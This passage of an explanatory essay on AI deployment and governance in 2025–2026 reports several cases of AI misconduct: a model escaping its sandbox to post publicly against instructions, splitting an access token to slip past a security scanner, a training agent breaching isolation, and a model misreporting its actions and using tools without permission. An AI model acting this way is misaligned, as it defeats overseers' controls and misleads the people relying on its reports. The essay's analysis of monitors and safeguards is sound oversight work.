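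Restoring the old version also could not undo anything users had done on the chatbot's advice that weekend, and it did not end the wider problem. There were accounts of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions before the update, and more followed. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examined the harms and OpenAI's response. It was prompted by an article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about users sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers. It is not known how many people this happened to.

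### Employees as the first users

OpenAI can learn from use without involving the public by giving a model to its own employees first. In spring 2026 it gave some of them monitored access to a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model, which had recently disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, behaved in ways that none of the company's release tests had covered (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

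In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit work on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. It was running in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to keep it off the outside internet. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, found one and posted the results.

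In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password for software. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. Each step could look harmless to a safeguard that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, by late July, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

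This is the best evidence for iterative deployment in OpenAI's documents, though OpenAI itself judged how well it worked. A small group of employees could find the failures while the company could still switch the model off. However, although OpenAI quickly closed the model's entry on GitHub, other contestants had already read it, and several later record-setting entries cited its method. That did no obvious harm, but the company would have been just as unable to take back a customer's data if the model had posted it.

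Testing before release can harm outsiders too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, which OpenAI was running to avoid that kind of harm. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do.

OpenAI has since tightened its pre-release rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Its most advanced models train without an internet connection, and a central control room can stop a research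 model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These rules keep changing in response to failures. On 20 September an agent in training got around its isolation through a badly configured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers. Emergent governance therefore continues during testing, but engineers rather than the public encounter most of the surprises.

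### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

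Waiting for evidence from users would have been a poor way to learn about this danger. The first sign of trouble might have been a break-in at a hospital that had never used the model and could not get its patients' records back. Defenders also need time, because a program's owner has to fix a flaw and then persuade everyone to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one system without it. Giving the model to defenders first let them start earlier.

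The short head start ended on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Whether this was safe enough depends on how well the safeguards detect attacks, since an attacker and a defender may ask the same question about the same code. Safeguards that are too loose help criminals, but tightening them too far gives security engineers a worse tool for honest work.

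OpenAI handled a similar risk in a similar way that September. Its *Path to Astra* announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability on the company's own scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company had already slowed its work in August, partly because of early evidence of this ability. OpenAI released the model anyway, with stronger safeguards.

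On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

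Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it did poorly on tests of *alignment*, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

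An invented example shows why the two faults are worse together. A shop owner asks an agent to draft an email cancelling an order. The agent sends the email, then reports that it has saved a draft. The owner finds out when the goods don't arrive, and may blame the supplier.

This fault would also have undermined iterative deployment itself, which relies on users noticing when something is wrong. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery on the screen, and OpenAI knew about it within days. Users are much less likely to notice a problem when the model gives them a false account of its actions. Limiting the model to trusted customers would not have helped much either. Restricting access works against people who want to misuse a model, as with Mythos Preview, but GPT-6.1 Astra could have overstepped while working for someone with good intentions.

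After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let deception block a release. The decision 17 months later was the kind that promise called for, though the promise may not have led directly to it. By then, models had to pass a test before release that was based on a lesson from users.

### Who sets the bar

Both companies were applying their own standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. The company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

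This arrangement puts people who know the model well in charge of judging it, but it also lets OpenAI design the tests, assess the results and decide whether they matter. For the public, the framework is imposed governance because users had no part in writing it, though nobody outside OpenAI imposed it on the company.

Outsiders set other checks, with very different amounts of force behind them.

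| Check | Who set it | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Its leadership and board |
| Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic's own decision |
| Staggered release of GPT-5.6 | US government, by request | Official pressure |
| White House accord | US government and AI companies | A voluntary promise |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | State lawmakers | Civil penalties |
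| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | Fines and limits on sales |

In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with each customer approved individually, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The government can make a request like this faster than it can pass a law, and can limit it to one model. But other companies get little idea of what the government will ask of them, and a company that refuses may not know what it is risking.

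California's 2025 law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if they break it. This partly removes the distinction between self-set and outside checks, though developers still choose much of what they promise. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It said its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The company could drop those extra practices most easily because it has no legal duty to keep them.

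On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The commitments are voluntary. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

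The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors can still begin with open questions, as AstraZeneca's did, but at first they will have no agreed minimum against which to fail anyone. Because each company will hire its own auditors, those who want their contracts renewed will have a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, and the law there sets rules on independence. The accord's value will depend heavily on details such as what the auditors may see and whether they can publish it. A company that misses a deadline may suffer for breaking a promise to the president, but it will not have broken a law.

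### Can a company hold back while its rivals do not?

The events of 2026 give some support to the view that self-imposed checks can survive competition. OpenAI cancelled a more capable model weeks before its planned launch, in a crowded market and without any legal requirement to do so. By its own account, halting training that autumn also set it back against competitors. AI companies have commercial reasons for caution too. A business that lets an agent send emails and change records will not keep paying for one that lies about what it has done, so on this kind of fault the AI company's interests mostly match its customers'.

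They agree less when the harm falls on someone else. Criminals may pay for an AI model and use it to hack a hospital that may not be a customer. Competition tends to drive out checks that protect such outsiders, as in Harré's model. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework allows for this pressure by letting OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The risk condition is a real limit, but OpenAI again decides whether it has met it.

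OpenAI has made an argument close to the pessimists' own. In a proposal published around the start of December, it argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not say where the limit lies or how to pass the check, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

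Companies have found it easier to call for a slower pace than to agree on one. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both joined such a call in September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Altman also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, doubted that the companies would easily agree. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with that kind of shortage gives up less by slowing down than it might appear to.

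OpenAI now wants governments involved as well. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks them to set basic safeguards immediately and strengthen them as they gain experience, which amounts to adaptive governance. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that companies should have to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. A binding rule of this kind might benefit OpenAI, which can afford the documentation more easily than smaller rivals can, and this is one reason not to let the largest companies write the rule.

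OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company may have fixed the faults, or it may have become more willing to accept them with competitors close behind. An outside auditor could find out which by running the same tests of honesty and permission on both models and comparing the results with the standard OpenAI set in September.
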